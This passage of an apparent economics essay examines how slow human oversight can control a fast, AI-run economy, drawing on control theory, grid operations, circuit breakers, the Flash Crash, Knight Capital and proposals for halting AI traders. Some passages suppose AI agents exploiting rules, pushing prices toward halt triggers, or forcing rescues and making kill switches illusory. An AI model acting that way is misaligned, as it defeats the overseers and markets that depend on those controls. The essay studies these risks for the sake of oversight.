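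Prices can also mislead people about things that do have a market. Hayek thought it an advantage that tin users don't need to know why tin has become scarce. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that they do need to know. If miners are on strike, a manufacturer should wait for the price to fall, but if the mines are running out, it should redesign its products. Futures markets, where people buy tin for later delivery, can help distinguish the two cases, since a short strike would barely move the price of tin for delivery in three years. But few goods have such markets, and an overseer needs to know the reason even more than a manufacturer does. AI traders that react to each other could make that reason harder to find.

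Cockshott and Cottrell add that firms also learn from orders. A supermarket orders from its warehouse far more often than it changes prices. An overseer who watched orders and stocks as well as prices could often tell a shortage from a speculative price rise, because stocks usually run down in a real shortage.

Firms may also meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. Weitzman expected producers to mislead planners about their costs before the planners set a tax or a cap, since both depend on those costs. Deceiving planners afterwards is harder if they can measure what firms do, but often they can't. For example, nobody can meter everything that seeps from an open-pit mine into nearby streams, so regulators may have to require a particular technology, which inspectors can at least see.

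Measurement can fail even when it looks easy. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Large firms could also manipulate a self-adjusting cap. Karp and Traeger's basic design assumes that no firm is big enough to move the permit price, but a firm that was big enough could bid up the price to loosen the cap. AI agents could search continuously for ways to exploit a rule that the legislature might not review for years.

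## How much delay an overseer can afford, and control in layers

A correction that comes too late can make a problem worse. Suppose banks have lent $50 billion more than is safe. The extra lending pushes up house prices, which encourages more lending, so the excess doubles every year. A shortfall in lending also doubles every year, because it pushes house prices down. From the second year on, a regulator makes banks cut lending each year by 1.5 times the excess in its latest figures. The table gives the excess in billions of dollars, depending on how old those figures are when the cut takes effect.

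| Age of figures | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Two years | 50 | 100 | 125 | 100 | 12.5 | −125 | −269 |

With two-year-old figures, the regulator cuts lending by $150 billion in year 5, although the excess has already fallen to $12.5 billion, and causes a credit shortage that keeps growing. No other multiple of the old excess would work either. If the regulator cuts lending by no more than the old excess, the excess keeps growing, and if it cuts by more, the swings keep getting larger.

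### The longest delay that can work

In continuous time, let y be the size of the harm, a its growth rate, T the delay, and b the strength of the correction. Then

dy/dt = a·y(t) − b·y(t − T)

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that no choice of b can stabilise this equation if aT is 1 or more. The paper is mainly about controlling processes such as the spread of heat.

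To see where the 1 comes from, suppose b equals a, so the correction exactly cancels the growth of a steady harm. If the harm is rising by 10 a year, figures that are T years old understate it by 10T, and the correction falls short by 10aT a year. When aT is above 1, this shortfall exceeds 10 a year, so the harm speeds up. A stronger correction does not help, because it overshoots.

The limit is 1.44 times the harm's doubling time. It applies to the weakest correction that could work, which would take a very long time to bring the harm down. Stronger corrections work only with shorter delays, as this table of the longest workable delays shows.

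| Strength of correction (b/a) | Harm grows 3% a year | 30% a year | Doubles every year | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 34 years | 3.8 years | 1.4 years | 44 days |
| 1.5 | 25 years | 2.9 years | 13 months | 33 days |
| 2 | 20 years | 2.3 years | 10 months | 27 days |
| 5 | 9 years | 13 months | 5 months | 12 days |

At 3% growth, every institution discussed so far is quick enough, even a court that takes five years to decide a case. If harms doubled every year, the US budget process would be too slow, because 20 months pass between the president's proposal and the end of the budget year. If they doubled every month, even the six and a half weeks between Federal Reserve meetings would be slightly too long.

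Forecasting relaxes this limit. The regulator can estimate today's excess, project its growth up to when the next cut takes effect, and subtract the cuts it has already ordered. With two-year-old figures and a correct forecast, the bank regulator would do exactly as well as it did with one-year-old figures. But any error in its estimate of today's excess also grows by a factor of exp(aT). If the excess doubles every year, a $1 billion error becomes $2 billion after one year and about $30 billion after the 4.9 years that the Google search case took.

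### What the limit applies to

This limit comes from an equation with one variable and applies to an economy only by analogy. An economy that doubles every year and makes people twice as rich needs no correction, because growth itself is not an instability. The limit matters only for harms that grow, such as unsafe debt, pollution or fraud, and these can grow at a different speed from GDP. Withdrawals in a bank run, for example, can double within hours even when the economy is not growing.

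The limit does not apply to some corrections, because they stop the growth instead of pushing back in proportion to the harm. If people obey a law that bans the cause of a harm, the harm stops growing when the law takes effect. Delay then multiplies the harm by the same factor of exp(aT), but does not make it uncontrollable. So a slow legislature may do better with bans and fixed limits than with continual adjustment, provided the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

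### Interest rates as a familiar case

Central banks have long had to work with delays. The economist Milton Friedman reported in 1960 that peaks in the growth of the US money supply had come an average of 16 months before peaks in business activity, with gaps ranging from 6 to 29 months. He thought that a central bank trying to smooth the economy with such long and variable lags would often make it less stable, so he wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate instead.

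In a more recent case, US inflation reached 5% in May 2021, and the Federal Reserve first raised interest rates in March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1% that June and had fallen to 3% a year later, partly because supply shortages eased. The whole process took about two years. With a delay that long and no forecasts, a central bank could stabilise a trend only if it took more than about 17 months to double.

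Central banks set interest rates according to where they forecast inflation will be in a year or two. Part of the delay in monetary policy might shrink in a machine-speed economy, because much of it is the time firms take to change their investment plans and prices, and AI-run firms could do that in minutes. The time a committee takes to agree would then make up more of the total delay.

### How much an overseer has to decide

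Overseers also need to make enough correct decisions. Suppose a regulator knows only that lending is somewhere between $50 billion too low and $50 billion too high. If errors double every year, then after a year lending could be anywhere from $100 billion too low to $100 billion too high. The answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether lending is too high, halves this range, and the regulator can then adjust lending by $50 billion to bring it back within $50 billion of the right level.

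Engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem. For a single quantity that grows by a factor λ in each period, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives the minimum flow of information from the measurements to the corrections as

C ≥ log₂ λ

bits per period. A harm therefore needs at least one bit of correct decision per doubling. With several unstable quantities, the requirements add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains.

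Some institutions can pass this test more easily than others. If the Federal Reserve picks one of four options at each of its eight yearly meetings, it makes 16 bits of decisions a year, enough to control one harm that doubles 16 times in that year. Voters choosing between two presidential candidates supply only one bit every four years, and controlling a harm that doubled every year would take four bits over that time. Elections alone could not control it, so voters would have to rely on officials to act between elections.

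The theorem gives only a minimum, and it assumes that the decisions are right. The same work on anytime capacity shows that if any message may be garbled on its way, the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size, rather than exponentially. Large deviations are therefore much harder to prevent, and a very large one remains a real possibility.

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby made a related point in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety. Suppose an overseer faces 12 kinds of disturbance, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each one. With three possible responses, there will be at least four different outcomes. To get a single outcome, the overseer needs 12 responses. A central bank can't use one interest rate to cool a housing boom in one region and revive industry in another. Either it needs more instruments, or somebody else has to deal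 with most disturbances before they reach it.

### Fast parts and a slow whole

The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out in 1961 when that kind of division is possible. They studied systems whose parts have strong internal interactions but only weak links to each other. Each part quickly settles into its own balance. After that, its internal proportions hardly change, and the whole system drifts slowly according to the weak links between parts. Anyone studying the slow movements can therefore describe each part by a few totals or averages.

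Suppose each day traders close half of any price gap between towns in the same region, but only 1% of any gap between regions. After a week, less than 1% of a gap within a region remains, compared with 93% of a gap between regions. An overseer who checks prices once a month can treat each region as having a single price and still have time to influence the differences between regions.

This is the best theoretical case for slow human oversight of fast machines, but it depends on the links between regions staying weak. If AI agents traded so freely between regions that they closed 30% of any gap every day, less than 1% of it would be left after two weeks. Differences would come and go before an overseer who checked monthly noticed them, and trouble in one region would quickly spread to the others. The slow movements could also speed up. If everything in the economy happened ten times faster,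 a monthly review would have to happen every three days.

### The layers of an electricity grid

Electricity grids already combine machine-speed control with human oversight. A grid stores little power, so supply has to match demand at every moment, and any mismatch changes the frequency of the current. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state and keeps the frequency at 60 cycles a second. The fastest layers in the table come from ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course for companies in the market.

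| Time scale | Who or what acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ to ½ second | Automatic reserves | Add power, or cut off customers who have agreed to it, when frequency falls too far |
| 4 seconds | Frequency control program | Adjusts the output of selected plants |
| 5 minutes | Dispatch program | Sets each plant's output and the price at each place |
| 1 day ahead | Buyers and sellers | Agree most of the next day's trades |
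| Months to years | Public Utility Commission | Approves price caps and market rules |
| 2 years | Texas legislature | Meets to pass laws |

Each layer leaves the next one a smaller or slower problem. Reserves stop a sudden fall in frequency, the four-second program spreads the remaining adjustment over more plants, and the five-minute program finds a cheaper way to meet the new level of demand. The day-ahead market gives owners time to start large plants and buy fuel. According to *RTO in America*, from the US energy regulator FERC, this market handles most transactions, so the real-time market has to deal only with differences from the schedule. A commissioner can set the price cap without knowing the grid's frequency at any given moment.

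The grid is easier to control in this way than an economy would be. Frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid, so a plant anywhere in Texas can detect a shortage within a fraction of a second, without waiting for a report. Everyone also agrees on the goal, which is to meet demand safely at the lowest cost. An economy has no equivalent signal, and people disagree about what it should produce.

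### Local prices that a machine calculates

Every five minutes, ERCOT's dispatch program chooses the cheapest pattern of output that meets demand without overloading any line. The local prices are made from the shadow prices of that calculation, as ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) explains. One is the cost of serving one more megawatt (MW) of demand. Each full line also has a shadow price, which is the amount that total costs would rise if the line could carry one megawatt less. For one full line, the local price is

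local price = system price − shift factor × shadow price of the line

where the shift factor is the share of extra power from that place that flows along the line. Suppose that the system price is $30 per megawatt-hour and the line's shadow price is $100. A plant with a shift factor of 0.4 makes the overload worse and gets 30 − 40, or −$10, so it would have to pay to keep running. A plant on the other side with a shift factor of −0.2 relieves the line and gets $50.

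This is close to Lange's planning board, except that a computer finds the prices before anyone trades at them. It also answers one of Hayek's objections, since ERCOT can set a separate price for every place every five minutes. But power companies are privately owned. They tell ERCOT what prices they are willing to produce at, and they buy fuel and equipment on ordinary markets. ERCOT also tells each plant how much to produce and may charge it for producing a different amount, whereas Lange wanted managers to choose quantities themselves.

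A plant's owner can exploit such a system if no other plant can relieve a crowded line. ERCOT therefore runs the calculation twice in each cycle. The first run produces reference prices, and the second caps the offers of plants that face too little competition.

Human overseers also cap the price the program can put on an overloaded line. If two plants' shift factors differ by only 0.02, the program has to move 50 MW of output from one to the other to free one megawatt on a line. With power at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, freeing that megawatt would cost $250,000, and prices in some places could rise above $125,000. ERCOT caps the shadow prices of lines at between $2,800 and $5,251, and the state's Public Utility Commission has to approve the caps and the method behind them. When a line's shadow price reaches its cap, the program stops raising it and leaves the line overloaded. Human operators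 can then reroute power, start more plants or cut off customers.

### Texas in February 2021

During a winter storm in 2021, people in Texas overrode the pricing program within a day but took too long to hand control back to it. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC and NERC, reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable over more than two days. To prevent a collapse, grid operators cut off a total of 23,418 MW of demand, mostly in Texas, in the largest such cut in US history. According to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024), the Texas grid ran at or below 59.4 cycles a second for just over four minutes on the morning of 15 February. The grid can survive nine minutes at that level, and a total collapse could have left Texas without power for weeks or months.

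During the blackouts, the price of power should have been at its ceiling of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so that every available plant would run and large users would cut back. At times it was as low as $1,200. ERCOT had to hold some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed the pricing formula treated those reserves as a sign that the blackouts were over. The commission held an emergency meeting that evening and ordered ERCOT to correct the prices. ERCOT's staff manually entered a value that raised the price to $9,000.

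ERCOT ended the last of the blackouts at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, told the commission that the price should have come down immediately. The delay lasted about 33 hours, during which the dispatch program would normally have set prices about 400 times. The monitor estimated that energy was overpriced by $16 billion over that period. Because many buyers owned power plants or had fixed their prices in advance, correcting this mistake and a separate one in the price of reserves would have changed payments through ERCOT by a smaller amount, $5.1 billion.

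The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021) tied the higher price to the blackouts but set no time for the manual change to end. It also suspended a consumer safeguard that had stopped working. Once power companies had earned a certain amount in a year, the price ceiling was supposed to fall to $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was higher. The storm made gas so expensive that 50 times its price could have been more than $9,000, which would have raised the ceiling. Even a self-adjusting rule needs somebody with the authority to switch it off when conditions leave the range it was designed for.

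The later stages of oversight were much slower. All three commissioners resigned, some utilities went bankrupt, and the commission later cut the price ceiling to $5,000. In June 2024, 40 months after the storm, the state's supreme court ruled that the orders had been lawful.

### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed too quickly for anyone to make a decision. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the voltage in Spain rose too high and power plants disconnected themselves.

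| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW in Granada disconnected |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand on their mainland grids. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

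Spanish operators can lower the voltage by manually connecting devices called shunt reactors. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. Faster switching might have helped, but the panel did not blame the blackout on slow switching alone. Many wind and solar plants ran at fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less of the excess than they were supposed to and faced no financial penalty for it.

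Automatic systems also made things worse. Plants disconnected to protect their own equipment, which raised the voltage for those that remained, so more of them disconnected. Both countries' emergency systems then automatically cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power but could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. This fits Ashby's law, because the fastest layer had no suitable response to a kind of disturbance that had never before caused a blackout in Europe. When an event leaves no time for a decision, automation is enough only if somebody anticipated the event or built in a response general enough to cover it.

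The panel published its final report almost 11 months after the blackout and recommended better automatic voltage control and new rules for power plants. It is reasonable for machines to act within seconds and for people to spend months learning why the machines failed, but this works only if the grid changes little in those months.

### Passing problems upward in Chile

In a layered system, somebody has to decide when a problem should move to a higher level. Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government began in Chile in 1971, had an explicit rule for this. The government was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to manage them, so an official, Fernando Flores, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. Beer planned to connect factories to a computer in Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages.

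Factories were supposed to send in figures every day. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how software compared them with forecasts and tried to tell a lasting trend from a one-off anomaly. If something looked wrong, the factory's own managers heard about it first and had a set time to fix it. Only if they failed did the alert go to the next level up, which had its own time limit, and so on towards the government. Officials would therefore see only the problems that nobody below them had solved, instead of long printed reports based on monthly or yearly data.

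If each level solves nine out of ten problems, then of 10,000 alerts in the factories, 1,000 reach the next level, 100 the one after that, and ten the one above. Senior officials need far fewer responses than there are kinds of trouble, because people at lower levels have already dealt with most of it. Beer based his five levels on the human nervous system. Medina (2014) reports in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* that when Beer explained them to Allende and came to the top one, which he had meant for the president, Allende said that level was the people.

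Cybersyn never ran as Beer designed it. The government had one mainframe available for the project, and specialists had to study every nationalised company to decide which figures to watch and what range was normal. The team produced preliminary software, an early economic simulator and a prototype control room. The project was still incomplete when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973.

The telex network did prove useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used it to find out which roads were open and to send fuel, materials and trucks where they were most needed. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina thinks it helped the government survive the strike. This is good evidence for the value of fast communication in an emergency, but not for the rule about passing problems upward, because people read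 and answered the messages themselves. Flores concluded that Cybersyn could not solve Chile's larger problems, such as inflation, the lack of foreign credit and the threat of a coup.

Texas uses a similar rule for congested power lines. If the dispatch program fails to relieve a line for more than 20 hours in any 30 days, the grid operator, ERCOT, has to change that line's price cap. Limits like these must suit the speed of the problem, because the time spent at each level adds to the total delay. Suppose a factory has two days to fix a problem, its industry's committee has a week, and the ministry has three weeks. A problem that none of them can solve reaches the president after 30 days. If the problem doubles every month, even the weakest correction that could work has to take effect within 44 days, which leaves the president two weeks.

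## Automatic limits and halts in financial markets

Stock and futures markets have run at machine speed for longer than any other part of the economy. Their regulators have already had to find ways to stop machines that trade too fast for anyone to follow. Mostly, people set limits in advance and other machines enforce them.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US trading in shares and futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Prices were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m., an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of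 the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule created a feedback loop. Suppose 40,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 3,600 in the next. If the buyers' computers then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000, the program sells 7,200, although nobody new wants to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed contracts around in much this way on 6 May. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. The same firm had once taken over five hours to sell as many contracts, using people as well as programs that took account of price and time.

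| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The asset manager's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computer pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |

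The pause came from a program that the exchange's owner, CME, calls stop logic. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When the program calculates that a chain of these orders would move the price beyond a preset range, it pauses the market. No person decided to pause trading on 6 May. The pause lasted five seconds, which was too short for a phone call but gave other traders' computers time to offer to buy.

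Individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Many trading firms' programs had switched off automatically because prices were moving too far, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Each withdrawal protected one firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else, much as Spanish power plants that disconnected in 2025 raised the voltage for the rest. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

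The market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all share trading after a large fall, did not trigger. It required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10%, and the Dow fell by at most 9.2%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule did not apply to falls of that size after 2:30 p.m.

Investigators released a preliminary report 12 days after the crash and their full findings on 1 October, nearly five months after it (SEC, 2010). They had to examine over 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010).

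The 2010 report did not settle what caused the crash. CME Group (2010) called the big sale genuine hedging and said its own safeguards had worked as designed. The sale made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts that CME Group counted that day, but this share understates its effect because the program sold all its contracts in 20 minutes. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 report had not mentioned, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders.

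### Knight Capital in August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code split large orders into small ones, and it had once counted the shares bought so that it would stop when an order was complete. But programmers had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the rest of the code.

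The new code reused a switch from the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that switch set activated the old code on the eighth server, which sent small orders without stopping. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as warnings. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked,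 which set off the old code on those servers too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the program that sent orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, enforcing the limit automatically could have stopped the trading about a second after it began. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

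A US rule had required such limits since 2011, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. The staff had mostly checked that existing controls worked, without asking what would happen if the order system failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a trading desk mistakenly used test data, but it fixed only the system involved. More than 14 months after the 2012 losses, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

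### What people decide and what machines do

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). The table lists the main current US safeguards.

| Safeguard | What people decide in advance | What the machine does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Which falls in the S&P 500 since the previous close count: 7%, 13% and 20% | Halts trading for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
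| Price band for a single share | How far a share may trade from its average over the last five minutes, usually 5% for large companies | Moves the band as the average changes, prevents trades outside it, and pauses the share for five minutes if its price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Check before an order goes out | Limits on the size and price of orders, and on the credit and capital that each customer and the firm may use | Blocks orders that break a limit or look like duplicates |
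| Kill switch | Who may use it, and sometimes a loss that triggers it | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones |

A circuit breaker can work without anyone knowing what caused prices to fall, but a kill switch is useful only if somebody knows which firm to cut off. If a person has to press it, each minute of hesitation costs money, about $10 million in Knight's case. Checks before an order goes out act earliest, but they cover only one firm at a time. They would probably have prevented Knight's losses but might not have prevented the Flash Crash, where each order could look reasonable by itself.

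Machines apply these limits within fractions of a second, but people take much longer to revise them. Regulators introduced pauses for single shares about five weeks after the Flash Crash. The current bands and the lower market-wide thresholds took effect in April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

### Whether halts calm markets

A halt gives traders time to find out what has happened and to bring in money, but the prospect of a halt also gives them a reason to sell early. Suppose a fund has to sell shares today, and selling at once costs it 1% more than spreading the sales over the afternoon. If it spreads the sales and a halt interrupts them, it loses 5%. The fund should sell at once if the chance of a halt is more than one in five. Its sale pushes the price down and makes a halt more likely, which may persuade the next fund to sell as well. Economists call this the magnet effect.

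*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds this effect in a model of a market with a circuit breaker. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money can't reduce their debts during a halt, so they sell beforehand to investors who think the shares are worth less. Volatility rises sharply as the limit gets closer, which makes the halt more likely. US data support these predictions. Overall, circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off.

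In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility.

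The distance between the limits may explain part of this. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end the day's trading, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. The American limits of 7% and 13% are six points apart. US shares hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 and never reached 13%, although that does not prove the halts stopped the fall.

Studies disagree on whether price limits on single shares calm trading or pull prices toward the limit. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a few shares that reached their upper limits during China's 2016 market collapse. By one of its measures, the pull was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that such limits calm trading,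 and it describes earlier research as contradictory.

The strength of the magnet effect depends partly on how regulators define the limit. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is weaker if high volatility, rather than a particular price, triggers the halt, because traders then have no fixed price to trade ahead of. The length of a halt also matters. A US advisory committee thought CME's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds is enough to interrupt a chain of automatic orders, but people need longer to read the news and decide what a company is worth.

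### Halting traders that nobody understands

All these safeguards predate AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that circuit breakers and kill switches would be "partly an illusion" in markets full of such agents. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, presented the paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026. He describes a speculative worst case and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

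Brunnermeier thinks AI agents may act on concepts that people do not have, so no explanation would help, while the agents can predict people fairly well. He calls this "asymmetric understanding". It differs from the case of a used-car dealer who knows that an engine is failing when the buyer does not, because the buyer would understand if somebody told her.

A central bank would find prices harder to interpret if it didn't know what traders were trying to achieve. If bond prices fall, it may conclude that investors expect inflation, because it knows roughly what investors want and how they react to news. Without knowing traders' aims, it couldn't infer from a price change what news they were reacting to.

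Brunnermeier links the kill-switch illusion to dependence on AI, because once banks need AI to lend and make payments, switching it off may do more damage than leaving it on. Brunnermeier also expects AI traders to set traps that force central banks to rescue them, and to change faster than regulators can adapt. By the same logic, AI traders that predict other traders well could profit from pushing prices towards the published level that triggers a halt.

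The Flash Crash counts partly against his argument, because the pause worked even though people needed months to explain the fall. People can halt a market without understanding the machines in it, but they need some understanding to judge when trading can safely resume and which traders to exclude. His argument is stronger for those decisions.

He recommends simpler and stricter rules, since an opponent who understands the market better than the regulator does will find the gaps in finely tuned rules. For example, a regulator could give every fund the same limit on borrowing instead of a limit based on a model of its risks. That would also restrict some safe funds.

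He would also keep part of the market free of AI. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* quotes him as saying that this part might be quiet in normal times but would take over essential trading if regulators had to shut the rest. Trading there would also keep people in practice. But if human traders normally handled 2% of the business and had to take over all of it, their workload would rise 50-fold during a crash. They could cope only if regulators decided beforehand which trades were essential.

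In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, doubts that AI is so different, because people are hard to understand too and finance already has ways of dealing with that. A lender who takes collateral doesn't need to know how the borrower thinks. Limits on borrowing and on the size of any one trader don't require that knowledge either. Rajan worries more about AI traders all acting alike, and he thinks a variety of models would help. To illustrate this, he asked three AI systems to improve a nursery rhyme and got three different verses. That is weak evidence, because systems that write different verses could still all sell when prices fall.

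*Ex Machina* simulates AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund, where leaving early pays if many others are about to leave. Simple learning algorithms withdrew too early and did so together, which made the fund more fragile. Language models came closer to what theory predicts, and differences in their beliefs made them less coordinated. The type of AI therefore matters as much as how many traders use it.

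### The Bank of England on agentic trading

British officials have begun to ask whether AI agents need their own safeguards. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, Computer Weekly reported. The bank rejected the charge in April and said it was simulating herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

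In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She warns that this could change quickly and that agents that react alike could make a crisis worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They will also consider whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

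Breeden does not propose a design. A guardrail that reacted to prices would be an ordinary circuit breaker. A guardrail that targeted a faulty model would need a list of the firms using that model and a way to identify its orders. Regulators would have to collect this information before a crash, since they could hardly do so during one.

Breeden and Brunnermeier would both consider influencing what AI agents aim for, and Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything the agents do. But she treats halts as something to design and test, while he expects them to disappoint. Central bankers at Jackson Hole were more concerned with immediate problems, Saphir reported for Reuters.

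### Stopping machines outside finance

Exchanges can halt trading with little harm because a halt changes nothing physical. Investors still own the same shares, and most can wait 15 minutes to sell them. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades, though they do this sparingly. After Knight Capital's accident, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear most of its losses.

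Outside financial markets, a halt can itself cause serious harm. If an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, the metal solidifies and can ruin the equipment. A hospital can't pause an operation halfway through, and nobody can undo a missed delivery of insulin after the patient has fallen ill. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although the mistake was in a single file, which the company withdrew within about an hour and a half.

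Breeden mentions that failure when she asks whether important financial firms need completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic services. Ukraine's banks have had such a scheme since 2022. Backups matter even more outside finance, because an overseer can credibly threaten to switch off a machine only if something else can do its work.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests a kill switch for the wider economy. Banks and card networks already block payments to people under sanctions, and they could cut off an AI agent in the same way, leaving it unable to buy computing power or materials. This could work well against a single rogue agent that depends on ordinary payments. But if AI agents ordered most of a country's food, cutting them all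 off would empty the shops within days, so a government would do it only in desperation.

Limits that act before a transaction carry over to the rest of the economy better than halts do. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its supplies and caps each week's spending at twice the normal amount. A fault like Knight's would hit the cap, but ordinary orders could continue until it did. A second check could compare orders with inventory and recorded use, as Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in.

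Growth would eventually make a fixed cap too low, so the hospital could base the cap on recent spending, just as the band around a share price moves with its recent average. But a moving limit doesn't stop gradual changes in the wrong direction. A large company's shares could fall by 4% every five minutes, or 39% in an hour, without leaving their 5% band.

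## Checking what machines have done

Limits and halts can stop a machine that trades too much or moves prices too far, but not one that stays within every limit while doing something its owner never wanted, such as ordering the usual quantity of the wrong medicine. Catching that mistake requires verification, which means comparing what the machine did with what people wanted.

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once machines can do nearly everything else, growth will be limited by the time people have to check the machines' work. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing a task by machine, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time.

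### What people can afford to check

The model numbers tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i,

cost of automating = i / K

cost of checking = w × t / S

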